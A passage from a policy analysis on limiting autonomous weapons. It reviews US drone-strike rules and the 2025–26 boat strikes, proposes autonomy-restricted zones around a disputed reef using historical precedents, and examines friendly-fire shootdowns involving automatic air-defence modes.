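| 2013 | Near certainty that the target is present and no non-combatant will be harmed | The president approved plans; agency heads could approve named targets if senior officials agreed | Summary in May 2013; redacted text in August 2016 |
| 2017 | Near certainty that no non-combatant will be harmed, with exceptions | Commanders, within approved operating principles | Secret until 2021 |
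| 2022 | Near certainty that the target belongs to an approved group and no non-combatant will be harmed | The president approved named targets | Redacted text in 2023 |
| 2025 | Not public | Commanders, with less oversight from Washington | No published text; Hegseth confirmed the press report |

The argument for delegating these decisions is that targets move and approval takes time. Hegseth described the 2025 change as "pushing authority down" to senior commanders, according to the 315th Airlift Wing, an American air force unit. A White House spokesman told the Washington Examiner, in *Trump eases requirements on military raids and airstrikes* (2025), that Biden-era bureaucracy had kept the military from doing its job. A senior defence official told CBS News that a faster process could weaken armed groups sooner, but also made flawed decisions and civilian deaths more likely.

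### Whether the rules reduced civilian deaths

In July 2016, the US director of national intelligence reported that the United States had carried out 473 strikes outside areas of active hostilities between 2009 and 2015, killing 2,372 to 2,581 combatants and 64 to 116 non-combatants. Independent organisations' estimates of civilian deaths were higher, ranging from just over 200 to about 900.

The government could use classified intelligence for its figures, but outsiders could not check that intelligence or see how officials had decided who was a combatant. Independent groups relied heavily on press reports and local witnesses for theirs, often in places that investigators could not safely visit. The official release gave a single total for seven years, with no breakdown by year or country, so readers cannot tell from it whether fewer civilians died after May 2013.

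Independent counts break the deaths down by year, and in Pakistan they show a steep fall in civilian deaths, most of it before the 2013 rules. Shyam Raman, Paul Lushenko and Sarah Kreps conclude from a statistical study that the near-certainty standard reduced civilian deaths there. This is plausible, but the standard's effect is hard to separate from that of other changes, including a large drop in the number of American strikes in Pakistan. Strict approval procedures also predate 2013. According to a leaked Pentagon study described by CBS News, strikes in Yemen and Somalia in 2011 and 2012 needed approval from seven decision-makers, any of whom could stop them.

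Near certainty also depended on what officials could see. In January 2015, an American strike on an al-Qaeda compound near the Afghan-Pakistani border killed two hostages, the American Warren Weinstein and the Italian Giovanni Lo Porto. Hundreds of hours of surveillance had not revealed that they were there. Software that assigns high confidence to a target can also be wrong because surveillance missed someone.

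When the 2013 rules became public, the ACLU, the civil liberties group that had sued to obtain them, asked where they applied, whether the president had waived them in particular cases, and how such strict standards fitted with reports of many bystander deaths. A 2016 executive order required the government to publish casualty figures every year, which might have helped answer the last question, but President Trump revoked the requirement in 2019.

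### Moving places in and out of the rules

In August 2016, the United States began bombing Islamic State fighters in the Libyan city of Sirte. The Obama administration designated the city an area of active hostilities, which exempted the campaign from the 2013 rules. American forces carried out about 500 strikes there by December, about nine times the 53 strikes that the director of national intelligence counted in 2016 in all the places where the rules still applied.

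The Trump administration used the same method in early 2017, before it replaced the rules. It approved Pentagon requests to designate parts of three Yemeni provinces, and then parts of Somalia, as areas of active hostilities. The Somalia designation was for at least 180 days. Strikes roughly tripled in Yemen that year and more than doubled in Somalia. The new designations were probably not the only cause, because the administration also wanted to fight armed groups in both countries more aggressively. General Thomas Waldhauser, who led US Africa Command, said he did not want to turn Somalia into a "free fire zone", so commanders may not have used all the freedom they had gained.

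Just Security's *The Muddy Middle* argues that the distinction between war zones and other places became blurred. The redesignations show this, but they also suggest that the military took the distinction seriously, because the Pentagon would have had little reason to ask for exemptions if commanders had felt free to ignore the 2013 rules.

Timing is a bigger problem for using such a rule to prevent war, because officials lifted the restrictions when they wanted to fight harder, but limits on autonomous weapons are most useful when tension is rising. Sterman (2022), in *America's Counterterrorism Wars in a Time of Transition*, warned that American counterterrorism campaigns could "quickly snap back" in a crisis, partly because Congress had never set an end date for the authority behind them.

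### The strikes on alleged drug boats

In 2025, the United States began killing suspected drug smugglers at sea, far from any conventional battlefield. On 25 July, President Trump authorised military force against foreign criminal groups that the government had designated terrorist organisations. Hegseth ordered lethal strikes on suspected smuggling boats on 5 August, and the first strike followed on 2 September. *Opinion & Order* (Engelmayer, 2026), a federal court ruling on the government's secrecy, gives this timeline and adds that Hegseth's order reportedly did not require the military to identify anyone aboard before attacking.

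By 30 November 2026, the strikes had killed 249 people, according to a running count by the human rights group WOLA (2025). That figure includes 23 people who survived an attack but were never found (*US Boat Strike Kills Six After Month-Long Pause*, 2026). The military said the boat it hit that day was carrying drugs, but offered no evidence. Some earlier identifications were also disputed. After a strike on 16 October 2025, the United States sent two survivors home to Colombia and Ecuador, and Ecuador released its citizen for lack of evidence (Cyprus Mail, 2025). A strike on 17 October killed three people on a boat that Hegseth linked to Colombian rebels, but Colombia's president said the boat belonged to a "humble family".

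The Trump administration told Congress in October 2025 that the United States was in an armed conflict with drug cartels. It argued that the cartels are organised, armed groups and that their drugs kill tens of thousands of Americans a year. In an armed conflict, the military could treat cartel members as enemy fighters and kill them without trying to arrest them. In peacetime, police or a coastguard would normally have to stop a suspected drug boat and could use lethal force only against a threat to life.

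Critics reply that drug smuggling is a crime rather than an armed attack. *America's War on Drug Smugglers at Sea Is Unlawful* (Chamberlin, Lusk and McNamara, 2026) calls the campaign an unlawful expansion of military force into law enforcement. In *Congress Has the Authority to Stop Extrajudicial Killings at Sea* (2026), Bert, a retired Coast Guard rear admiral, describes the dead as civilians and argues that Congress could use the annual defence bill to end the strikes.

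The critics have the stronger case on the public evidence. Selling a deadly product is not fighting, and the government has not shown that, before the strikes began, the cartels were waging the "protracted armed violence" against the United States that the Tadić test requires. The government's full reasoning is in a Justice Department memo that the public has not seen.

The administration took a different position on the War Powers Resolution, a 1973 law that generally requires a president to end "hostilities" within 60 days unless Congress approves them. The Justice Department argued that the law did not apply because the boats' crews could not endanger American forces, which were attacking largely with drones from a safe distance. Techdirt's *Trump OLC On Boat Strikes* (2025) objects that, by this reasoning, the less dangerous the victims are, the easier it is to justify killing them.

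The government thus claimed to be in an armed conflict when that allowed it to kill, but denied that it was engaged in hostilities when that label would have limited how long the strikes could continue. A rule triggered by hostilities could be reinterpreted in the same way. The argument about distance would also apply to almost any attack by uncrewed systems, because their operators are rarely within an enemy's reach.

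### What a rival could learn from these rules

The 2013 rules showed that a geographic limit can work inside a large military and intelligence bureaucracy. Agencies had to submit plans, consult lawyers and seek approval before striking. A geographic limit on autonomous weapons could be simpler to follow, because a commander would only need to know whether a boat was inside the zone, while the 2013 standard of near certainty required a difficult judgement about every target.

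Outsiders had much less reason to trust the limit. The full text of the 2013 rules became public only after more than three years and a lawsuit (The Intercept, 2016). When the ACLU sued for the 2017 rules, the government refused to acknowledge that they existed. A foreign government that relied on the standards published in 2013 would have had no official notice that they had changed.

The government has been more secretive about the boat strikes in one respect, disclosing the attacks but not the legal memo behind them. A judge found that the Pentagon had treated the memo as its effective law and policy for the strikes, according to the ACLU's *Court Rejects Bulk of Trump Administration's Rationale* (2026). The judge also held that the memo might still be privileged, and the two sides were still disputing its release in late November 2026, as Kalmbacher (2026) reports in *ACLU says Trump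 admin 'abrogated' all its own excuses*.

In the reef case, a president could remove a similar limit by privately designating the surrounding waters an area of active hostilities, and the captain of the foreign cutter would have no way of knowing.

This comparison may be too pessimistic. The United States did not write its drone rules to reassure al-Qaeda, so it had no reason to warn its targets of a change. A government that wanted to calm a rival would have reason to publish its limits and announce changes to them. Congress could also write a limit into law, which a president could not replace with a secret memo. However, the boat strikes show that a president can still get around a legal limit by reinterpreting its terms.

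## Zones where autonomous weapons would be barred

American presidents could redraw the drone-strike areas in private because no other government was party to the rules. If two rivals agreed on an autonomy-restricted zone, neither could change its boundaries alone. Either could still break the agreement, so its effectiveness would depend largely on what the zone bars and whether the other side would notice a breach.

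### Three strengths of zone

A zone can have one of three rules:

- **A full ban** keeps out every uncrewed military system, including unarmed survey drones.
- **An unarmed-only rule** admits uncrewed systems that carry no weapons.
- **A ban on autonomous engagement** admits armed uncrewed systems as long as a person decides on every shot.

The owner gives up the most under a full ban, which removes cameras that could have shown what the other side was doing and may lead navies to send crewed ships instead. An unarmed-only rule keeps the cameras but does not prevent collisions or seizures. It also needs a careful definition of "unarmed", because a small boat packed with explosives can look like a survey boat.

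A ban on autonomous engagement would restrict governments little in peacetime, when most want a person to decide anyway, but rivals could hardly verify compliance. According to the 2024 CNAS report, outsiders can realistically observe an uncrewed craft's position and movement and, in some cases, whether it is armed. They cannot readily tell whether a person or software is in control. They also cannot easily count the craft in an area, because many are small or hard to detect, so some could go unnoticed even under a full ban.

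### Where the zones might go

In their 2021 paper for CNAS, Horowitz and Scharre suggested that states could declare some areas off-limits to autonomous systems. Their examples are demilitarised zones, overlapping territorial claims, other countries' exclusive economic zones and the airspace above them, and airliner routes.

Airliner routes should be the easiest to agree on, since no government weakens a territorial claim by keeping weapons away from passenger jets. Exclusive economic zones would be much harder, because they can extend 200 nautical miles from the coast and the United States and China already disagree about what foreign militaries may do in them. A ban there would give China some of the control over foreign forces that it has long sought.

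The main objection, which Horowitz and Scharre raise themselves, is that the risk of escalation is greatest where states disagree about territory, and governments in these disputes may fear that keeping their forces out will weaken their claims or their freedom of navigation. Japan, for example, says there is no territorial dispute over the Senkaku Islands, which China also claims. Signing an agreement about a "disputed area" there would concede that a dispute exists. Horowitz and Scharre therefore expect zones to work best where both sides already accept that a dispute exists and have arrangements for keeping their forces apart.

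Shugart doubts that the United States and China would accept permanent restrictions on specific places, and proposes that they instead agree in advance on the types of area where uncrewed craft would operate only unarmed. Either or both militaries could then announce the locations when tension rose. This avoids a long negotiation over a map, but it leaves the hardest decision for the moment when each side most wants to look firm. Armed boats already in the area would also have to leave, which could look like a retreat. Governments could reduce that problem by agreeing beforehand on the size of the area and the time allowed for withdrawal, so that only the coordinates would need to be announced.

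### What older zones suggest

*Monitoring Demilitarised Zones in the Age of Uncrewed and AI Systems* (Bosack, 2026), by a former deputy secretary of the UN Command's armistice commission in Korea, cites research finding that demilitarised zones after wars can reduce the risk of renewed fighting by 90 per cent. But governments that want peace may be more willing to accept such zones, so the zones may reduce the risk by less than that. Other agreements have restricted nuclear weapons, warships or military bases in particular places.

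| Arrangement | What it limits | Who checks | What outside powers promised | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-weapon-free zones (from 1967) | Making, acquiring or hosting nuclear weapons | International Atomic Energy Agency | Not to use or threaten nuclear weapons against members, though some have not ratified | No member has acquired nuclear weapons |
| Antarctic Treaty (1959) | Military bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests | Member states, whose observers may inspect any station at any time | No separate guarantee, but both Cold War rivals joined | Still in force, with no serious military breach |
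| Åland convention (1921) | Forts, garrisons and most warships on and around the Finnish islands | No permanent inspectors, but a Soviet and later Russian consulate under a 1940 treaty | Signatories would respect the islands' neutrality | Failed in the Second World War, then returned |
| Egypt–Israel peace treaty (1979) | Troops and heavy weapons in Sinai and a strip of Israel | Multinational Force and Observers | The United States would secure a monitoring force | No war between the two states since |
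| Montreux Convention (1936) | Tonnage and length of stay of outside navies in the Black Sea | Turkey, which controls the straits | Several naval powers accepted the limits | Still in force, despite disputes over ship types |
| US–Soviet special caution areas (1989) | Hampering the other side's forces in ways that could cause harm | Local commanders and a joint commission | None | Little tested |

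The Antarctic Treaty offers one way to handle competing territorial claims. Seven states claim parts of the continent, and the British, Argentine and Chilean claims overlap. Under Article IV, a state gives up no claim by joining, and nothing it does while the treaty is in force can strengthen or weaken one. An agreement barring autonomous weapons around a disputed reef could copy this clause. Governments would find it harder to accept there, because a reef may be near shipping lanes, fishing grounds or a rival's naval base.

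The nuclear zones show how much a zone depends on outside powers. *The Geography of Nuclear Restraint in a Fragmenting Order* (Samuel, Pirnavskaia and Hesse, 2026) describes five zones created by treaty, each with protocols for the five recognised nuclear powers to sign. The Central Asian zone has clear territorial limits and raises few questions about transit. Four of the five powers have ratified its protocol, and the United States has signed but not ratified it. The Southeast Asian zone also covers continental shelves and exclusive economic zones, and none of the five has joined its protocol. Concern about navigation is a major reason, although some of the officials and experts consulted for the paper also blamed a lack of early consultation.

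Southeast Asia has nevertheless remained free of nuclear weapons, so neighbours can restrain each other without promises from the great powers. But two countries that claim the same reef would gain less from keeping out their own armed drones if a third country's navy regularly sent armed drones through. That navy would be more likely to cooperate with a small zone than with one covering hundreds of miles of sea.

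The Montreux Convention is easier to enforce than a ban around a reef in open water would be, because warships from outside the Black Sea have to pass through Turkish waters to enter it. Ordinarily, outside navies may keep no more than 30,000 tons of warships there in total, a cap that can rise to 45,000 tons, and each ship must leave within 21 days. But states have stretched the convention's categories. Lawyers commonly read it as barring aircraft carriers, but the Soviet Union called its carriers "aircraft-carrying cruisers" and Turkey let them through. The main categories of surface warship start at 100 tons, which would leave out many drone boats. The limits on passage also did not stop Ukraine from launching sea drones from its own coast.

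In Sinai, international observers count troops and equipment. Egypt may keep up to 230 tanks in the western part of the peninsula, while the original treaty allowed it only lightly armed police in the strip next to Israel. When Egypt later needed more forces to fight militants there, Israel agreed to exceptions. This flexibility probably helped the treaty survive, but it depends on both governments knowing roughly what forces are there.

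In June 1941, Finland landed thousands of troops on the demilitarised Åland Islands a few days before it was officially at war with the Soviet Union. A state that expects to fight has a strong reason to occupy a demilitarised area first, or to stop its enemy from doing so. States would be under the same pressure to break a rule against autonomous weapons in the last days of a crisis.

The US–Soviet *Agreement on the prevention of dangerous military activities* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1989) requires much less of governments. Either side may propose a "special caution area", but both must agree to create it. Commanders there must stay in contact and avoid hampering each other in ways that could cause harm. If one side reports harmful interference with its control networks, the other must stop any that its own forces are causing. Either side can end the arrangement for an area by announcing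 a date and time.

Officials presented the agreement as covering only unintentional acts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pact on Accidental Clashes OKd*. Unlike the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea, the agreement covers "any military aircraft", which would include drones. But it defines a commander as an individual in charge of a craft or unit, so an autonomous boat would need a named person whom the other side could contact. The Soviet Union dissolved less than two years after the agreement took effect, so there is little evidence of how a special caution area would work in a crisis.

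### The firearms rule on the India–China line

India and China have no agreed border in much of the Himalayas. A 1996 agreement forbids either side to open fire within two kilometres of the Line of Actual Control, which separates their forces, but does not require soldiers to leave their guns behind. The agreement is a closer precedent for a ban on autonomous engagement than any treaty that removes weapons, because it restricts how soldiers use weapons they already have.

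The rule's hardest test was the clash in the Galwan Valley on 15 June 2020. Hundreds of soldiers fought at night with stones, clubs and their fists, and both sides kept to the rule even as comrades died. India's foreign minister later said that the Indian troops had been carrying firearms but had not used them because of long-standing practice under the border agreements.

The wider restraint failed. The 1996 agreement also called for ceilings on troops, tanks and heavy guns near the line, but full implementation depended on the two governments agreeing where the line was, which they never did. After the clash, each moved tens of thousands of troops towards the border. Indian media reported that India had given its commanders more freedom to use firearms, and in September each government accused the other's troops of firing warning shots, the first reported gunfire on the line in 45 years.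 According to CNAS, some Indians now see the border agreements as nearly meaningless because both sides regularly violate them.

The firearms rule probably lasted longer because it was simple. The two sides did not have to agree exactly where the line was to know that a rifle had gone off nearby. Soldiers could also keep fighting without guns and not break the rule, though the fighting still killed people. At a reef, a rule against shooting by uncrewed craft might similarly lead to more ramming and jamming. That would be an improvement if it prevented deaths, but the rival would have to recognise a breach as easily as a gunshot.

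### Sentry guns in the Korean demilitarised zone

The Korean demilitarised zone is a strip about 240 kilometres long and four kilometres wide between North and South Korea. In the 2000s, Samsung developed the SGR-A1, a sentry robot with cameras, pattern-recognition software and a machine gun, for possible use there. It became a standard example of an autonomous weapon guarding a border, but the public evidence that it was one is weak.

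Reports conflict about whether South Korea deployed it. Military Periscope's *Armed Combat Robots Tested On DMZ* (2010) cites a Korean news agency report that the army was testing armed robots at a guard post on the southern side of the Demilitarized Zone. Three years later, TribLive's *Militaries' growing use of ground robots raises ethics concerns* still described deployment on the border as a plan. SIPRI's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by a Swedish research institute, reports that the model had been retired and never fielded in the zone, though South Korea had tried it in Iraq and Afghanistan.

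The army most likely ran a trial at or near the zone but did not adopt the robot. SIPRI's denial rests partly on the 1953 armistice, which prohibits weapons in the zone. The prohibition is weak evidence about what was there, because both Koreas have long kept armed guard posts inside the zone.

Accounts also differ on whether the SGR-A1 could fire by itself. *The South Korean Sentry* (Velez-Green, 2015) cites academic and press reports that it could select and engage targets under human supervision. Samsung denied this and said that an operator had to approve each shot. One piece of evidence for the autonomous option is a Samsung engineer's remark that a human "should" make the final decision. This is weak evidence, because the engineer could have said so whether or not the gun was able to fire by itself.

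The Super aEgis II, a later South Korean gun turret that can detect a person three kilometres away in daylight, has a clearer autonomous option. Its manufacturer, DODAAM, originally designed it to carry out the whole process alone, including a spoken warning. Prospective buyers worried about mistakes and asked for safeguards. DODAAM then offered three modes. In one, an operator must enter a password to unlock the gun and then give the order to fire. The company said all its customers had chosen this mode. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates have reportedly used the turret to guard air bases and other sites, but SIPRI found that South Korea had not fielded it in the demilitarised zone.

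South Korea now has remote-controlled guns in the zone. Bosack reports that it has installed grenade launchers and heavy machine guns, along with cameras that use AI to recognise people and vehicles. When the two Koreas exchanged fire in May 2020, South Korean troops tried to fire one of the remote-controlled weapons, but it failed. None of these sources shows that a gun in the zone has ever chosen and fired at a target by itself.

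That could change, as South Korea's low birth rate is shrinking its army and the government has a three-phase plan for the zone. In the first phase, uncrewed systems would join the soldiers there. In the second, many of the soldiers could move to a control centre further back. In the third, the systems would operate autonomously and people would step in only when something went wrong.

Velez-Green makes the best case for autonomous sentries. Seoul is only about 35 miles from the demilitarized zone, and attackers crossing in several places at once could overwhelm operators who had to approve every shot. Guns that fired faster would make an invasion less likely to succeed, and so less tempting. They could also be fixed in place and short-ranged, which would show North Korea that they were defensive.

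The argument depends on everyone inside the zone being an enemy combatant. Bosack notes that North Korean defectors sometimes cross it and that soldiers do manual work there, carrying axes that can look like rifles on a thermal camera. A human guard could also make the terrible mistake of shooting a defector, but has a chance to notice that the figure is alone and walking with raised hands. SIPRI notes that the SGR-A1 could reportedly recognise some surrender gestures, though sentry guns of that generation could not distinguish civilians from soldiers. More recent software may do better, but a thermal image may not contain enough information to tell them apart. Bosack recommends human control of every system in the zone that can use force, but would accept autonomy for fixed, unarmed sensors.

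In 2018 the Koreas also agreed to keep drones at least 10 kilometres from the dividing line in the west and 15 kilometres from it in the east. North Korean drones entered the South's airspace in 2022, the South sent drones north in response, and both governments later abandoned the agreement. The older armistice has no rules for uncrewed systems. Bosack therefore wants agreements to state which systems may enter a zone and what they may do there, since a rival may treat anything the text does not mention as a violation.

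### Why a setting is harder to ban than an object

A state can keep a physical object, such as a tank or a nuclear warhead, out of an area, and an inspector with enough access can confirm that it is absent. An engagement mode, however, is a setting that a boat carries with it into the zone.

The difference also affects how much warning a rival gets. Satellites and observers would notice if Egypt moved a tank division to the Israeli border. A boat's owner could turn on its autonomous mode by radio in seconds, or program the mode to turn on if the radio link failed. The rival would learn of the change only after the boat fired, and perhaps not even then, because a shot from a remote operator would look the same.

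The presence of some physical weapons is hard to verify too. The United States does not disclose whether particular ships carry nuclear weapons, and an outside observer usually cannot tell. The South Pacific treaty deals with this by letting each member decide whether to admit foreign ships that might be carrying them. Nuclear-weapon-free zones rely mainly on checks of nuclear material in member states, but there is no equivalent check for software, which a navy can copy onto another boat.

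Negotiators can avoid part of the problem by choosing a rule that people can observe. They could forbid any uncrewed craft to fire in the zone, whether a person or a machine made the decision. This would resemble the Himalayan firearms rule, and a breach would be obvious, but possibly only after someone had been killed. Where a single shot could start a war, a rule allowing only unarmed craft is safer because the other side can object when it sees a weapon, before it is fired.

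### A zone for the reef

Suppose the two states that claim the reef agree on an unarmed-only zone extending 12 nautical miles around it. The main terms might be these:

- No uncrewed craft carrying a weapon or explosive charge may enter, whoever operates it and whatever its owner calls it.
- No uncrewed craft may fire into the zone from outside.
- Unarmed uncrewed craft may enter if they broadcast their identity and position. If they lose their link, they must leave by a published route.
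- Each state may keep one crewed patrol ship in the zone, below an agreed tonnage and for no more than 21 days at a time.
- Nothing either state does under the agreement strengthens or weakens its claim.
- Either state may withdraw after giving 72 hours' notice.

The 12-nautical-mile distance gives people time to react. An armed boat travelling at 30 knots would take 24 minutes to reach the reef from the edge of the zone, compared with six minutes if the zone extended only three nautical miles. In 24 minutes, a captain could photograph the boat, warn it and call headquarters. The ban on firing into the zone matters because missiles can cross that distance.

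Under these terms, the uncrewed vessel carries no gun, and it heads out of the zone when the cutter turns towards it and jamming cuts its link. The cutter's crew could still catch it and tow it away. A further clause could require states to return captured craft within a few days, as China and Iran did with the American drones they seized. The owner would still risk losing the vessel's data, but the vessel's software would not endanger anyone on the cutter.

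The bargain would not restrict both sides equally. If one state has many coastguard cutters and the other relies on cheap drone boats, an unarmed-only rule on its own would favour the state with the cutters. The limit on crewed ships is meant to compensate for this. The weaker state would probably insist on that limit, which might lead the stronger state to refuse the zone. In that case, they could still use Shugart's approach, agreeing on the terms for uncrewed craft now and letting either side propose activating them when a confrontation began.

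## Automatic fire modes of air and missile defences in a crisis

An autonomy-restricted zone that keeps out armed drones may still admit crewed warships, many of which carry guns and missiles that can open fire automatically. The *Ethical Autonomy Working Paper* counted at least 30 countries with defences that can operate this way under human supervision. A government that wants to stop machines from starting a war must therefore decide what to do about weapons its ships and bases already depend on.

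### From operator approval to automatic fire

Aegis, the combat system of American cruisers and destroyers, links their radars, computers and missiles. The computer keeps a record, called a track, of each object the radar detects. The crew sets conditions, such as speed, height and heading, and sets how the system responds to any track that meets them. In the most restrictive settings, people choose the target and order each launch. In the least restrictive, Auto-Special, the ship fires at every track that meets the conditions unless someone stops it.

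Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, can operate in semi-automatic mode, where it cannot fire until an operator approves, or in automatic mode, where it fires unless an operator intervenes. In *Patriot Wars*, the engineering psychologist Hawley (2017) calls the automatic mode "mostly an all-or-none" setting because it gives operators few points at which to influence an engagement. The designers adapted this mode from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was no risk of hitting an airliner by mistake.

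Close-in guns such as Phalanx are a ship's last defence. They can search for, track and shoot at a missile without help. Some American ships also have a computer that coordinates several weapons. According to the Navy training text *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)*, this computer either recommends an engagement to the operators or, in automatic mode, fires the weapons and launches decoys itself.

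*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the American AI policy group ARI, notes that all three systems can engage targets without a person pulling the trigger for each shot. In automatic mode, they are autonomous weapon systems, although a crew supervises them. In the U.S. Army's *Critical Thinking with Paul Scharre*, Scharre stresses that such crews can quickly take back control. He compares an unsupervised weapon to an Aegis ship whose whole crew left after switching it to Auto-Special.

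After 35 years of work on Patriot, Hawley concluded that a poorly trained crew makes an automated system fully automatic in practice. An Army general described the crew's job to him as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People are bad at watching a screen where nothing happens and then intervening at the right moment.

### The time available

The curve of the Earth hides a low-flying missile from a ship's radar until the missile is close. With both heights in metres, the radar's range in kilometres is roughly 4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height). For a radar 20 metres above the sea and a missile at 5 metres, the range is about 28 kilometres. A missile travelling at 300 metres per second covers that distance in about 92 seconds, and one travelling at 850 metres per second covers it in about 32 seconds.

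The crew cannot use all of that time. If it wants to destroy the missile at least 5 kilometres away, an interceptor that averages 900 metres per second needs nearly six seconds to get there. That leaves about 70 seconds to detect, identify and fire at the slower missile, but only 21 for the faster one. A gun with a range of 2 kilometres has less than seven seconds to shoot at the slower missile and little more than two for the faster. With so little time, it makes no sense to ask an operator to approve each burst.

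A well-drilled crew might make one decision in 21 seconds, but probably not eight decisions at once. Hawley accepts that a large salvo could overwhelm operators who approve every shot or who supervise the machine too closely. A radar aircraft can give a ship more warning if one is overhead and working.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, nine Iraqi ballistic missiles threatened areas that Patriot was defending. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged that Patriot had stopped eight of them and probably the ninth. Patriot also shot down two friendly aircraft.

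### Who fired in the worst mistakes

Published accounts of seven shootdown incidents point to automatic fire in only one, the loss of an American F/A-18 in 2003.

| Incident | Where the misidentification arose | Who or what fired | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian airliner, Persian Gulf, 1988 | Crew of the cruiser *Vincennes* | Crew, with the captain's approval | 290 |
| British Tornado, Kuwait, 2003 | Patriot software | Patriot crew | 2 |
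| US F/A-18, Iraq, 2003 | Patriot radars and operators | Accounts differ: automatic launch or a human order | 1 |
| Ukrainian airliner, Tehran, 2020 | Iranian missile crew, using a misaligned radar | Operator, without permission | 176 |
| US F/A-18, Red Sea, 2024 | Crew of the cruiser *Gettysburg*, with faulty equipment | Crew, on the captain's decision | 0 |
| Three US F-15Es, Kuwait, 2026 | Not public | Reportedly a Kuwaiti fighter | 0 |
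| US F-16, near the Strait of Hormuz, 2026 | Under investigation | Another US aircraft | 0 |

On 22 March 2003, the computer of a Patriot battery classified a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) found that the software's criteria were too broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, not just those Iraq was known to have. The jet's identification equipment, which should have answered a coded signal from the battery, had also failed without the aircrew knowing.

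The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired on the Tornado jet. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed. The British inquiry listed "autonomous" operation as a contributing factor, meaning that the battery lacked its own links to headquarters, not that the launcher fired by itself. American investigators found that the crew had followed the rules of engagement and fired in "perceived self-defense", according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

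Eleven days later, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. In the official summary, two batteries and a command centre all mistook his jet for an Iraqi missile, and each unit's report made the others more confident. The command centre then ordered two launches, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004).

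Hawley gives a different account. After the Tornado incident, commanders had left Patriot in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby so that someone could check again before anything fired. Radar interference then produced a false missile track. An officer ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. There was no missile to intercept, and the interceptor homed in on White's jet.

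Hawley's account of the launch itself is more convincing. He led the Army's later work on operator vigilance, and he explains how the mistake happened, which the official summary does not. If he is right, the software chose a false target and fired at it, but a person unknowingly removed the last safeguard.

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, which had taken off from Bandar Abbas while the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and reported that it was descending towards them, but recordings from the ship's Aegis combat system showed it climbing and transmitting a civilian code. The US Navy's investigation found that Aegis had worked as designed. The captain had less than four minutes to decide whether to fire, and the airliner had not answered radio warnings.

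On 8 January 2020, Iran was expecting an American counterattack after firing missiles at bases in Iraq, but it had left its airspace open to airliners. A Revolutionary Guard unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 minutes after take-off. Iranian investigators said the unit had not realigned its radar after moving, so the airliner appeared to come from the wrong direction. The operator could not reach his commanders and fired without the required permission. Canada, which lost many citizens and residents, considered this explanation incomplete.

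On 22 December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired at two American jets that were returning to their carrier, mistaking them for Houthi cruise missiles. The crew of one jet ejected, and the second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the ship's identification equipment and data link had been failing for weeks, but the people on watch believed they were working. After the first report of the shooting, almost five minutes passed before the officer in charge of the watch tried to stop it. Navy investigators still held the captain responsible because other information available to him showed that the decision to fire was wrong, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

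The war with Iran has produced at least two more cases. U.S. Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributes the loss of three jets during an Iranian attack in March 2026 to Kuwaiti air defences. That wording suggests a ground-based battery, but TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (2026) relays a report that a single Kuwaiti fighter shot down all three. Toropin's *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (2026) reports that an American aircraft shot down an American F-16 on 4 December. Neither account mentions an automatic mode.

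These cases suggest that requiring a person to approve the shot does not necessarily make a weapon safer. CNA (2018), an American research organisation, reached the same conclusion from ground wars, noting that friendly fire caused 17 per cent of US casualties in major combat in Iraq in 2003. But the cases do not show that automatic fire is safer. We cannot compare the error rates because nobody has published how many hours these systems spend in each mode.

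If the *Vincennes* had fired automatically, and only at low, fast tracks, it would probably have spared Flight 655, because the airliner was climbing. An automatic Patriot would have shot down the Tornado as the Patriot crew did, perhaps sooner. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defences, argues that human control has sometimes become "effectively meaningless". That describes the Patriot crews, who were trained to trust the software. It fits the *Vincennes* less well, because its crew had real control and correct data but misread the data.

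### When automatic mode is worth the risk

A commander can set out the choice as an inequality. Automatic mode pays when

*p* × *s* × *V* > *n* × *e* × *C*

- *p* is the probability of an attack during the period.
- *s* is the added survival, meaning how much automatic mode raises the chance of surviving that attack.
- *V* is the value at risk, such as the lives aboard the ship.
- *n* is the number of harmless tracks that come within range.
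- *e* is the error rate, or the chance of wrongly firing at each of those tracks. Since people also make mistakes, only the errors that automatic mode adds should count. If it makes fewer than the crew would, *e* is negative and automatic mode always pays.
- *C* is the cost of a wrongful shot, including the chance that it starts a war.

The values below are invented for illustration. They measure costs in lives, over one day.

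| Term | Peacetime patrol | Wartime |
|---|---|---|
| Attack probability (*p*) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20 |
| Added survival (*s*) | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Value at risk (*V*) | 300 | 300 |
| Harmless tracks (*n*) | 200 | 200 |
| Error rate (*e*) | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Cost of a wrongful shot (*C*) | 250 | 10 |
| **Expected lives saved** | **0.009** | **4.5** |
| **Expected lives lost** | **0.5** | **0.02** |

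The estimate of peacetime harm assumes that a mistaken shot hits an airliner with 150 people aboard and carries a 1 per cent chance of starting a war that kills 10,000. In wartime, a mistaken shot would most likely kill a few friendly aircrew, and the war has already started. Lecture slides on Patriot from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) similarly compare thousands of possible deaths from failing to stop a missile in wartime with fewer than ten from shooting down a friendly aircraft.

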